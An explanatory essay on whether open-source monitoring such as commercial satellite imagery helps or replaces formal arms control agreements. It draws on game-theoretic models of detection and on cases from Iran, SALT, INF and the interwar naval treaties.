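# Open-Source Monitoring and Formal Agreements: Does Independent Transparency Help or Replace Treaties?

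## What is open-source monitoring, and what would it replace?

Open-source monitoring means using public or commercially sold information to track what a state or a company does. The people who do it work outside government and do not need the watched party's consent. They read satellite images, company filings, court papers and social media posts. They have mostly watched missile bases and nuclear plants, and recently began watching AI data centres. Governments have watched each other's weapons for much longer, using spy satellites and, under some arms control treaties, inspectors. Open-source monitoring might help rivals reach an agreement, or it might persuade them that they can do without one.

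A uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan, in Iran, shows how an outside analyst's position differs from an inspector's. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel and the United States began a bombing campaign that day and the inspection never happened. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. An inspector inside the plant would have known its location and could have checked for the material.

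An analyst with a modest budget can still buy images of the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, where diplomats believe the plant lies. The IAEA, shut out since the bombing, has also had to rely on commercial images. IAEA (2026) records "regular vehicular activity" in images of the entrance to the tunnel complex, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The vehicles might have been moving uranium or clearing rubble. The agency also saw activity at two other bombed sites, Natanz and Fordow, but PBS reported that it acknowledged it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose" of the activity without access.

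Any researcher could have bought those images, but a private analyst can only publish findings. The IAEA formally put the observation to Iran on 6 February 2026 and, on the same day, asked to examine the plant whose location Iran had not declared. It made the request under Iran's safeguards agreement, the treaty that governs inspections there. Four days earlier, Iran had written that threats against it made normal safeguards "legally untenable", and the inspectors have still not been inside the plant.

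### Why a finding is not yet a judgment

In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft, an American arms control negotiator with long experience, distinguishes monitoring from verification, two terms that people often confuse. Monitoring is gathering data relevant to an obligation, while verification is the process by which the parties judge, at the political level, whether someone is keeping that obligation. Inspectors only monitor. Under the US-Russian treaties they may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because identifying a violation may require information from other sources.

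According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), State Department officials judge treaty compliance by reviewing the available intelligence, listing the treaty obligations in question and weighing the suspect actions against them. Where the data or the obligations are unclear, they qualify the finding with a phrase such as "likely violation". The United States has never demanded perfect detection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, it has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it expects to catch militarily significant violations in time to respond.

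A case in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) shows that two countries can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether it proves a violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required each side to build its large early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s the United States spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Nobody disputed that the radar was there, but the Soviet Union argued that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. The United States raised the matter formally in 1983, but Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar only in 1989, when he wanted further treaties.

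The other case concerns the START treaty of 1991, which barred the parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested what was in effect its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads, and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The United States decided not to press the point, and the treaty's commission settled on a red-painted box, fixed to the missile's container, to tell the two apart. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the Krasnoyarsk radar had much military value, whereas the RS-24 let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have fielded. Yet the more serious RS-24 breach never led to a formal complaint, while the radar breach led to a six-year quarrel, and better photographs would not have changed either outcome.

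### The ladder of sources

Evidence about a weapons programme comes from sources that differ in how much access they require. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which it uses to check others without entering their territory. Cooperative measures, such as declarations, data exchanges and on-site inspections, need the consent of the state being watched.

| Source | Who holds the information | Does the watched state have to consent? | Who can see the result |
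|---|---|---|---|
| Public records and commercial imagery | Companies, researchers, private citizens | No | Anyone who can find it or pay for it |
| National technical means | The watching government | No, though a treaty can forbid interference and concealment | That government and whomever it chooses to tell |
| Declarations and notifications | The watched state, then its treaty partners or an agency | Yes | Usually the other parties, sometimes the public |
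| On-site inspection | The inspecting government or agency | Yes, normally within agreed limits | The parties or the agency's member states |

Open-source monitoring draws on satellite pictures and other public information. One company, Planet, photographs the entire Earth daily at a resolution of 3.7 metres. Pavel Podvig and Decker Eveleth, in a chapter for UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describe a fitness app whose published data revealed military bases and a flashcard app that helped researchers identify nuclear weapon stores. Tenders, lawsuits and shareholder reports have exposed military projects long before any announcement. But nobody can schedule such discoveries, because they depend on what people happen to post and who happens to notice.

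As monitoring methods reveal more about what is inside a building, fewer people get to see the findings. When the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, it shared its evidence with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) is marked "For official use only" and addressed to the agency's board and the UN Security Council. Outsiders often learn what such reports contain from journalists who have seen a copy. Rivals, allies and voters can all examine findings from the start only when those findings come from public sources, although a government keeps some control over what satellite companies under its jurisdiction release.

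Consent matters even for monitoring that does not formally require it, because a state that objects to being watched can hide things. The Soviet Union at first called American reconnaissance satellites illegal, then stopped objecting in 1963. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the mid-1980s, points out that this acceptance was only tacit, and that the treaties relying on national technical means never defined the term. But under those treaties, from 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means and not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification. No comparable promise protects a private analyst's sources, and Podvig and Eveleth think a universal one is unlikely.

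### What a treaty supplies besides information

In 2021 independent researchers used commercial images to find large fields of new missile silos in the Chinese desert, and American officials publicly backed the finding. China neither confirmed nor denied it, and had no reason to, since no agreement obliged it to report or limit its silos. A treaty would, to begin with, have defined China's obligations, which takes careful drafting. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) counts 124 agreed definitions in START and 90 in its successor, New START. Many early compliance disputes between Washington and Moscow arose from vague wording.

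A treaty can also give the parties a baseline, an agreed count or description of what exists at the start, for judging later changes. Each side declares its holdings and, under some treaties, inspectors check the declaration on site. Ifft warns that without an agreed baseline, establishing quantities during later reductions could be very difficult. Even an accurate outside tally of silos is not a baseline if the state that owns them has not accepted it. How far a public tally can substitute for an agreed baseline is debatable. On Iran, the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* quotes the view that any agreement must begin from the facts on the ground, and that only IAEA inspections can establish them.

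Treaties can also give their members the right to ask questions and inspect sites. New START allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Such rights can go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but Ifft reported in 2014 that no member had ever done so.

Each of the main US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties set up a confidential commission to handle disputes, where the parties could discuss classified material. The START commission alone had issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements by 2005. These commissions help only if the parties use them. The United States raised the 9M729 missile with Russia in 2013, but the commission for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned such missiles, did not formally meet about it until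 late 2016. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the two governments never reached a common understanding of the facts.

The last element is the consequences of a violation. Under international law, violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose is a "material breach". Depending on the agreement, the other parties may refer the case to the Security Council or withdraw. Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and the record supports this. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 2003, but the Council had still taken no action two years later. The United States declared a material breach of the INF Treaty in December 2018, and the treaty had ended by the following August.

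Formal verification can also miss violations. RUSI's *Disarmament and Non-proliferation Verification* notes that inspectors may examine only what the parties agreed they could, and that governments rarely manage to renegotiate those terms. Inspections in Iraq before 1991 missed its illegal weapons programmes, which were discovered only after a war had given inspectors nearly unlimited access. Outside researchers can follow any lead, but they lack a settled way of authenticating their findings so that governments can act on them.

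### Three things that monitoring might replace

The claim that open-source monitoring "substitutes" for arms control can mean three things. It might replace a treaty, so that states restrain themselves without an agreement because others can see what they do. It might replace a treaty's verification provisions, so that the agreed limits remain but inspectors no longer check them. Or it might replace the effort to negotiate, so that governments stop seeking limits or inspections they would otherwise have pursued.

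Some treaties have operated without inspectors. The first strategic arms agreements, in 1972, relied on national technical means and had no on-site inspections. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, and its limits stayed in force for another eighteen years with satellites and other remote sensors as the only check. Governments did the monitoring in both cases, but the cases still show why evidence that a provision can be replaced is weak evidence that a treaty can be. The agreements stood without inspections, and in 1972 leaving inspections out may have made an agreement possible.

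Showing that monitoring had replaced a treaty would require an example of a state that restrained itself because outsiders could observe it. The Chinese silos are not such an example, because researchers exposed them without limiting how many China could build. A more promising candidate is what Patton and Podvig call demonstrative verification, in which a state tries to prove its compliance to the public through a published procedure.

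Lost negotiating effort is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires knowing what governments would have done with less information. An absence of talks proves little, since governments avoid talks for many reasons. Iran is at least one case where diplomacy has continued despite plentiful imagery. The IAEA uses images of Iran's bombed sites in place of the visits it cannot make, but they are a poor replacement for inspection. The safeguards agreement remains in force, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding that inspectors return. The four countries complained that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

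### Two hypotheses and what each predicts

The stepping-stone hypothesis holds that outside monitoring makes later agreements easier, because rivals start talks with shared facts and a provisional count. If it is right, we should see public findings appear before talks, and negotiators cite them in proposals or open with numbers close to the published ones. We should also see agreements more often for weapons that outsiders can observe well, and governments asking for inspections aimed at whatever the images leave unclear.

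According to the substitute hypothesis, governments that can already learn enough from outside monitoring see less reason to take on the political burden of negotiating verification. If this is right, official effort would fall as public coverage improves. Ministers would cite the coverage as a reason not to seek inspections, and watched states would cite it as a reason to refuse them. Any new agreements would contain fewer cooperative measures than older ones on similar weapons.

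Some observations fit both the stepping-stone view and the substitute view. Suppose two rivals, each confident of what it can see, sign a limit with no inspections. This is a closed deal, while an open deal would grant added access. A supporter of the stepping-stone view would cite the treaty as evidence, and a supporter of the substitute view would cite the lack of inspectors. Both could be right, since the first is talking about agreements and the second about verification provisions.

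Politics can also produce either pattern without monitoring. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts see the major treaties of 1987 and 1991 as the result of warmer US-Soviet relations, not the cause. Better relations bring treaties and openness together, and a downturn can end talks just as demand for outside images rises. Counting treaties before and after commercial satellites arrived would therefore show little about the effect of monitoring. Records of why officials made their choices are better evidence, as are comparisons between weapons that differ in visibility during the same period. In one such comparison, US-Russian treaties have limited silos, submarines and bombers, which satellites can count, but when Ifft wrote in 2014, no treaty had ever limited warheads in storage. The stepping-stone hypothesis predicts this difference, but the satellites belonged to the negotiating governments.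 Podvig and Eveleth expect a state entering an arms control agreement to keep relying only on data providers it fully and directly controls.

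## Why might outside monitoring make agreements easier to reach?

Two rivals can both want fewer weapons and still keep building them because each fears that the other would secretly cheat on a limit. Outside monitoring should ease that fear if it makes secret cheating harder. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a mathematical model of how good monitoring has to be before rivals can agree, and compares it with negotiations from the 1920s to 2003. Governments did most of the monitoring in those cases, so applying the model to public images rather than spy satellites requires further argument.

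### What each side gains and risks

In the model, one state, the armer, could develop a new weapon, and another, the watcher, wants to prevent this. The two are also bargaining over something they both want, such as territory. In each round, the watcher either makes an offer or takes a costly step, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. The armer decides whether to allow inspections and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. If the investment fails, the armer can try again in the next round. If it succeeds, the watcher learns of the weapon at once, because the armer wants it to know. The watcher has to make better offers from then on.

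Without a deal, a state that wants a weapon keeps investing in it, and its rival either tolerates this or responds with force or an arms race. Either way, the two waste resources they could have shared. Under a deal, the state gives up the weapon, and its rival makes it better offers until it catches the state investing. The state is still tempted to cheat, because it might finish the weapon before anyone notices.

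In a closed deal the watcher has only its own means of detection. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal is possible if, and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W−V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | What a benefit in the next round is worth today, as a fraction of its full value |
| λ | The chance that one round of investment produces the weapon |
| τ | The unilateral detection probability: the chance that the watcher notices a round of investment that has not yet produced the weapon |
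| k | The cost of one round of investment |
| S | The joint gain from a deal: what the two save by avoiding arming or conflict |
| W | What the armer can expect once it has the weapon |
| V | What the armer can expect if the watcher catches it and the deal ends |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of getting the weapon times the gain from having it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the armer expects to lose by cheating. The most it can lose is a reward of S, because a watcher that gave more would be better off without a deal. The armer loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, or if it fails and the watcher notices.

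To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let δ be 0.95, λ 0.1, k 0.05 and S 1, and let the gain from successful cheating, W−V, be 4. The temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.05, or 0.33. The expected loss is 0.095 + 0.855τ, so τ must be at least about 0.27 to deter cheating. The watcher can therefore miss almost three quarters of the armer's attempts. If W−V doubles to 8, the temptation rises to 0.71 and τ must be at least about 0.72. A smaller joint gain would also raise the required τ.

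Frequent checks also help, because they leave the armer less time to finish before the watcher reacts. Suppose the watcher in the harder case can look and respond twice as often, and each half-round carries half the cost and half the chance of success. The required τ falls from 0.72 per round to about 0.34 per half-round, which amounts to a 57 per cent chance of noticing over a full round.

The condition explains why some limits need closer monitoring than others. A ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred, because a few secret bombs matter far more to a state that should have none. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never produces false alarms. They note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state that complied might be punished anyway. False alarms are a concern with open sources because anyone can publish an accusation.

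### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

If outside monitoring cannot show whether a state is complying with an arms agreement, the state can let inspectors in. But the inspectors may also learn where its air defences are weak or which officers are disloyal. This transparency-security trade-off limits how much access a state can safely grant.

Access has a ceiling because, if inspections improve the watcher's prospects in a war enough, the watcher will do better by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The armer can foresee this, and it can expel the inspectors and arm openly. An open deal must therefore give each side at least what it could get by breaking out, and there has to be enough to divide between them. A deal is possible only if the level of access needed to deter cheating is also low enough to be safe.

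Suppose satellites give the watcher a τ of 0.5 when it needs 0.72. Inspectors could make up the difference, but the deal fails if any inspection thorough enough to do so also shows the watcher how to win a war. If better satellites reached 0.72 by themselves, the two sides would not need inspectors and would avoid this problem. This is the main theoretical reason to expect outside monitoring to help agreements.

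Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. They apply the same reasoning to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases would have addressed what critics saw as a loophole, but it could also have given the United States targets, and Iran might have refused any deal that included it.

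Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, can make both problems worse. An outsider can easily tell a battleship from a freighter, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States have nevertheless accepted nuclear inspectors, partly because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of their armed forces, so inspections reveal little about those forces. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit, and the superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and by the 1980s satellites supported so many American military operations that Washington considered inspections too dangerous.

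### The model and the historical record

The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited large warships but provided for no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and governments could follow the work through spies and press reports. In 1932 Britain's Admiralty wrote that, on the number of ships and the size of their guns, "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". It accepted that a navy might hide a small excess in tonnage, but thought a large one would soon be discovered. This is the closest of Coe and Vaynman's cases to open-source monitoring, because newspapers supplied some of the evidence.

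The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so watching from outside was not enough. Inspections could have worked, since Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War and even the French admitted the system was effective. But Britain would not accept inspectors on its territory, because they would have discovered how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

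In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of strategic missiles and bombers on both sides, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept inspections either, since these might reveal details of their warheads. Eight years later the SALT I agreement limited missile launchers, and each side checked the other by satellite. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves.

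In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze talks had failed because the United States launched spy satellites between the two negotiations. But American spy satellites had already been flying for about four years when the freeze talks began, and SALT I dates from 1972, not 1979 as the appendix has it, which is the year of SALT II. Satellite coverage did improve between the negotiations, but other conditions changed too. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, and by 1972 it had largely caught up. It had also moved its long-range missiles into silos that looked nothing like its space launch pads, which made the photographs easier to interpret. Better satellites probably made SALT I possible, but this comparison cannot show that they were sufficient.

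The talks that led to the INF Treaty of 1987 could not rely on satellites alone, because the intermediate-range missiles were small and their mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American weapons plants. Washington insiders called the American proposal "Fruit Loops", because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

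By the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American engineers were working on a narrower method. One Soviet factory assembled both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. An X-ray sensor at the factory gate could tell them apart by measuring the second stage, without anyone opening the canister. Soviet leaders were also becoming less afraid of inspections. In August 1986, the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces. The head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe, but the political members outvoted him.

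Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal became possible once both governments decided that inspections were safe enough. The documents support this, but they don't show why the Soviet leadership changed its mind. A leader who expects better relations has less reason to worry about what inspectors learn. The case therefore fits the model but doesn't rule out the more common view that the treaty followed from Gorbachev's wider change of policy.

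Their example of a deal that no level of access could have supported is a disarmament deal with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, so the United States did not trust its own intelligence to detect cheating. To be convinced, it would have needed inspections of Saddam's palaces and of the Special Security Office, which concealed weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. But the United States was trying to get Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at sites that mattered to Saddam's safety.

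Coe and Vaynman claim that, without the trade-off, the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. This is hard to establish. They themselves report that American officials mostly took Iraq's resistance as a sign of guilt, and that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. More satellite pictures would probably have made little difference, since the evidence in dispute was inside buildings and in people's heads.

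No one measured τ or W−V in any of these cases. Coe and Vaynman judge from official papers whether monitoring seemed good enough, and it is easy to conclude that it was wherever a deal followed. The naval case is the least open to this objection because in 1921, before the first of the treaties, the Admiralty already expected to hear "from one source or another" about any battleship or submarine under construction.

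### When better watching leads to better hiding

If monitoring made SALT I possible, better technology might make more treaties possible. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that this depends on three things. The first is how far a technology improves unilateral monitoring. It may let a government see smaller objects, look more often or pay less for each picture. Such improvements raise τ without making a treaty riskier to sign, because the satellites take the pictures whether or not a treaty exists.

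The second is demonstrable control, which means the watcher can limit what a tool collects and prove this to the state being watched. A human inspector offers little of it, because the host can choose the route and confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is easier to trust, because both sides can agree on where it points and how sharp its pictures are. The watcher may have to reveal how a more advanced sensor works to prove what it cannot detect. Even after agreeing to the INF sensor, the Soviets complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

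The third is concealment, which can make agreements harder or easier to reach. If a state gets better at hiding violations, the watcher needs more access to be equally confident, but a state that gets better at hiding secrets unrelated to the treaty can admit inspectors more safely. Vaynman thinks most new methods of concealment would do both, and that it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

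A state that knows what satellites can see also knows what to hide and how to build a convincing decoy. In 1979 American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of their reconnaissance satellites, and leaders in Congress questioned whether the United States could still monitor SALT II. Commercial satellite owners advertise much of this information about their own satellites. The Chinese silos that researchers found in 2021 may include such decoys. Some analysts suspect that China wanted people to find them, as part of a "shell game" in which outsiders cannot tell which silos hold missiles. If so, even an accurate outside count of the silos might be a poor guide to the size of the arsenal.

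Vaynman thinks constant satellite coverage could also help agreements, because it may persuade a government that hiding is pointless. It can also make inspections less risky, since a government reveals nothing by letting an inspector learn a base's location if anyone can already buy a picture of it. In the model's terms, public images may increase both the access a government can safely allow and the chance of detecting cheating. On balance, she expects small satellites to make agreements more likely.

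She was less hopeful about some other tools. A drone over foreign territory could easily stray from its agreed route, and the host would struggle to tell what it had recorded. Artificial intelligence (AI) can search images much faster than people, but a host could not easily know what else an adversary's system might infer from data collected during an inspection. AI can also produce fake satellite images, which analysts may detect only after a decision is due. She therefore expected AI to make agreements less likely overall, although it would help with outside monitoring.

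Her main recommendation is that governments judge whether a treaty is verifiable by what publicly accessible tools can detect, and demand fewer inspections. She suggests calling these tools "international technical means." Her proposal would make open sources part of how states check a treaty, contrary to what Podvig and Eveleth expect.

### Whose chance of detection rises?

Great powers already have their own satellites, so commercial images may add little to what they know. For example, Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* (2021) argues that US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, had probably known about the Chinese silos long before researchers announced them. If so, the announcement hardly changed the American τ.

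Coe and Vaynman's basic model has one state that can arm and another that monitors it, but their appendix also covers two states that can both arm. They show that a deal in that version requires good enough monitoring of both sides, because a single joint gain has to reward both for complying. The reward each state needs is its temptation to cheat divided by the chance that its cheating is detected.

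In the first set of invented numbers, each state's temptation is 0.33. Suppose that a great power would notice a failed attempt by its weaker rival with probability 0.9, while the rival would notice one by the great power with probability only 0.3. The weaker state then needs a reward of about 0.36 and the great power one of about 0.89. These total 1.25, more than the 0.95 available, so no closed deal is possible. If commercial images raised the weaker state's chance of noticing to just over 0.5, the two rewards would fit within the 0.95 and a deal would become possible, even though the great power had learned nothing new.

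Smaller states have shown that they want such images. CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022) recounts that days after Russia's invasion in 2022, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked private satellite companies for high-resolution pictures "in real time". He made the request in wartime and not as part of a treaty, but it shows how companies can supply surveillance that a country could not carry out itself. Coverage is also becoming more frequent. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports a calculation by Igor Morić of Princeton University that the world's commercial satellites, used together, could photograph every place on Earth every few hours. But a state that buys images instead of launching satellites depends on companies that may refuse to sell, or whose governments may stop them.

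Public images help a great power more in acting on a violation than in detecting it. In the model, both sides receive the same signal, so the watcher never has to prove what it saw, but real intelligence is usually secret. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to expose violations but don't because they fear revealing their sources and methods. If punishment requires allies or sanctions, a violation that only one government can see may go unpunished. After researchers published images of the Chinese silos, Strategic Command could come close to confirming them without showing anything from its own satellites.

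Legislatures have a similar problem, because they often have to take the executive's word that it could catch a cheater. The Senate's debate over SALT II was largely about whether the administration could detect Soviet violations. Coe and Vaynman treat such disputes as disagreements about how tempting and how visible cheating would be. If inspections carried no risk, negotiators could give the most sceptical senators the monitoring they asked for. Public images might reassure some of them at less risk about objects that satellites can see. The images would offer much less reassurance about mobile missiles or warheads in storage.

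Voters also respond to publicly available satellite images. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos 2021) reports survey experiments in which commercial satellite images strengthened or weakened the effect of the government's claims on public opinion, depending on what the images showed. After his 2018 summit with Kim Jong-un, President Trump announced that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat, and within months researchers published images of thirteen hidden missile bases. Images could similarly help a government defend a treaty that its rival is keeping. However, the experiments measured only opinion, so they cannot show that images have made any government more willing to sign a treaty.

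Publicity can also make restraint harder to maintain. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) finds that the United States sometimes concealed other countries' nuclear violations when it thought that it could not reverse a programme and that disclosure would lead others to break the rules, either because cheating would seem common or because they would feel threatened. Governments can't conceal violations that outside analysts have already published. Outside analysts may also make it harder for a government to overlook a violation for the sake of an agreement, as Washington did with Russia's RS-24 missile.

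## Why might it reduce governments' reasons to negotiate?

Open-source monitoring could also give governments less reason to negotiate. A government that can follow its rival's forces through public sources may find the rivalry less of a burden, and so have less to gain from a treaty. It may still want a treaty but see no need for inspectors. Or the voters and officials who would have pressed for an agreement may come to think that outsiders are already dealing with the problem.

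### A deal with less to save

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the joint gain from a deal, S, is what rivals save by not arming or fighting. A state that cannot tell what forces its rival has may build for the worst case or keep more forces on alert than it needs. If public images reduced this waste, a treaty would save the rivals less, and each would have less to lose by cheating.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the temptation to cheat was 0.33, S was 1, and the watcher's chance of detection, τ, had to be at least about 0.27. If S halves to 0.5, the expected loss from cheating falls to 0.0475 + 0.4275τ, so τ must be at least about 0.66. If S drops below about 0.35, the deal fails even when detection is certain.

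This argument extends Coe and Vaynman's model, and their own version rules it out. They define the outcome without a deal as one in which the watcher makes the same choices whether or not it detects arming, because it already assumes its rival will arm. The chance of detection therefore doesn't affect what either side gets without a deal, and raising that chance can only make a deal easier.

Real governments are less well informed. They may be sure that a rival is arming but not know how fast or with what, so they can use better information even when no treaty exists. Coe and Vaynman make a similar assumption, that admitting inspectors may make a conflict less damaging overall because the watching state can respond more effectively. Images bought without the watched state's consent could have the same effect.

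The required τ also depends on who benefits from the cheaper rivalry. If the watcher benefits, the armer is just as tempted to cheat, but if the armer benefits, it has less to gain from the weapon because it is already doing better without one. The table holds the armer's prospects once it has the weapon constant.

| Joint gain from a deal (S) | Required τ if the watcher gets the whole saving | Required τ if the armer gets the whole saving |
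|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | No deal possible | No deal possible |

The same images would also raise τ, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Suppose τ rises from 0.2, which is too low for a deal when S is 1, to 0.5. A deal then becomes possible unless the images also cut S by more than about 37 per cent, assuming the watcher gets the whole saving.

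Deals are more fragile when both states can arm, because both states' rewards must come out of the same joint gain, S. If each faces a temptation of 0.33, their rewards must total at least 0.66, even if each is certain to catch the other arming. A joint gain of 0.5 in the next round is worth only 0.475 today, so no deal is possible at any level of monitoring.

Public images are unlikely to halve the joint gain in most rivalries. States arm to gain an advantage as well as to guard against what they cannot see, and information does little to reduce the wish for an advantage. Britain could already follow its rivals' shipbuilding when it negotiated the naval limits of 1922, but this did not make their battleships cheaper to match. Commercial images may barely change τ or S for great powers with their own satellites. The argument is more plausible for a weaker state that has been arming based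 on guesses about its rivals' forces.

Rivalry may not be safer even if monitoring makes it less burdensome. Images that show where to strike make an attack more rewarding. They would shrink the joint gain from an agreement, as in the table, but a government would lose interest in talks because force had become more attractive, not because it felt secure.

### Who watches when cheating is easy to see

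Some treaties have their own inspectors, while others rely on members to complain about one another. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) explains the difference by who suffers when a state cheats, whether their own government wants to protect them, and how easily they can detect the cheating. Governments have limited money and staff, and they can save both by not setting up a central body to look for cheating that the victims will notice anyway.

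Dai takes the idea from research on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. Congress makes it easy for citizens and interest groups to complain when an agency harms them. These complaints work like fire alarms, alerting Congress to problems so that it does not have to check every agency's work itself.

Trade agreements rely on a similar system. An exporter that faces an illegal import restriction soon notices and usually knows which country is responsible. It tells its government, which can take the case to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO enforces its rules only when a member files a complaint.

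When a state cheats on an arms treaty, the victims are other states, which badly want to know about the cheating but may see no sign of it. Dai argues that this is why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has central monitoring by the IAEA's inspectors. If a treaty has only two parties, each might watch the other, but a central body becomes more efficient as more countries join.

Cheap satellite images could reduce the need for inspectors in some arms treaties, making them more like trade agreements. A government that can buy a picture of new missile silos can see both the violation and who committed it, so it has less reason to pay an inspectorate to look for silos. Dai's theory therefore predicts that treaties would lose some of their verification arrangements as outside monitoring improves, but not that the treaties would disappear. Trade rules have survived without WTO inspectors,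 and so has the 1997 ban on landmines, for which campaigners do much of the monitoring.

The loss should also be uneven, because governments would give up inspections of things that satellites can count but keep them for warheads in storage or centrifuges in a tunnel. Iran fits this pattern, since Western governments still want inspectors there despite years of commercial satellite images. INF inspections ended in 2001 on a date the treaty had fixed in advance, so their end doesn't show that satellites replaced inspectors.

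The theory offers less support for relying on private analysts. Dai uses "low-cost monitor" to mean someone who experiences the cheating directly, and warns in a footnote against including non-governmental organisations (NGOs) just because their work costs governments nothing. An analyst has to find the violation, for example by searching thousands of images for silos, and somebody has to pay for the search. A government that gave up its inspectors because analysts were doing the work would depend on whoever paid the analysts.

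Dai describes one way private monitoring can discourage official effort. Governments often have little interest in exposing human rights abuses, so NGOs do much of the work, and this "further reinforces the underinvestment by states". By contrast, the states that would expose a weapons violation are also its victims, so they have a strong interest in monitoring for themselves, and private monitoring is less likely to make them stop.

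Dai compares treaties on subjects as different as money, trade, weapons and the environment, choosing breadth over depth and using the cases to illustrate the theory. The amount of central monitoring in these treaties varies with how easily victims can detect cheating. But the cases do not show that governments dismantle an inspectorate once detection gets easier, so they do not establish the substitute hypothesis.

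### Does private action satisfy the public?

Governments sometimes negotiate because voters, campaigners or their own officials want them to. If these people think private analysts are keeping watch, they may press less hard for a treaty. The most comparable experiments concern companies that limit their own pollution. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) proposed that companies can use modest voluntary limits to prevent much stricter laws. This is political pre-emption, in which private action removes the demand for public action before a government acts.

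The researchers ran separate experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental regulation. Audubon, an American bird conservation society, helped with the study of activists. Each experiment gave people information about voluntary environmental programmes and tested how this affected their demand for government regulation. In all three groups, relatively modest programmes dissuaded people from seeking stricter rules, though one might expect activists and officials to be harder to satisfy than ordinary voters.

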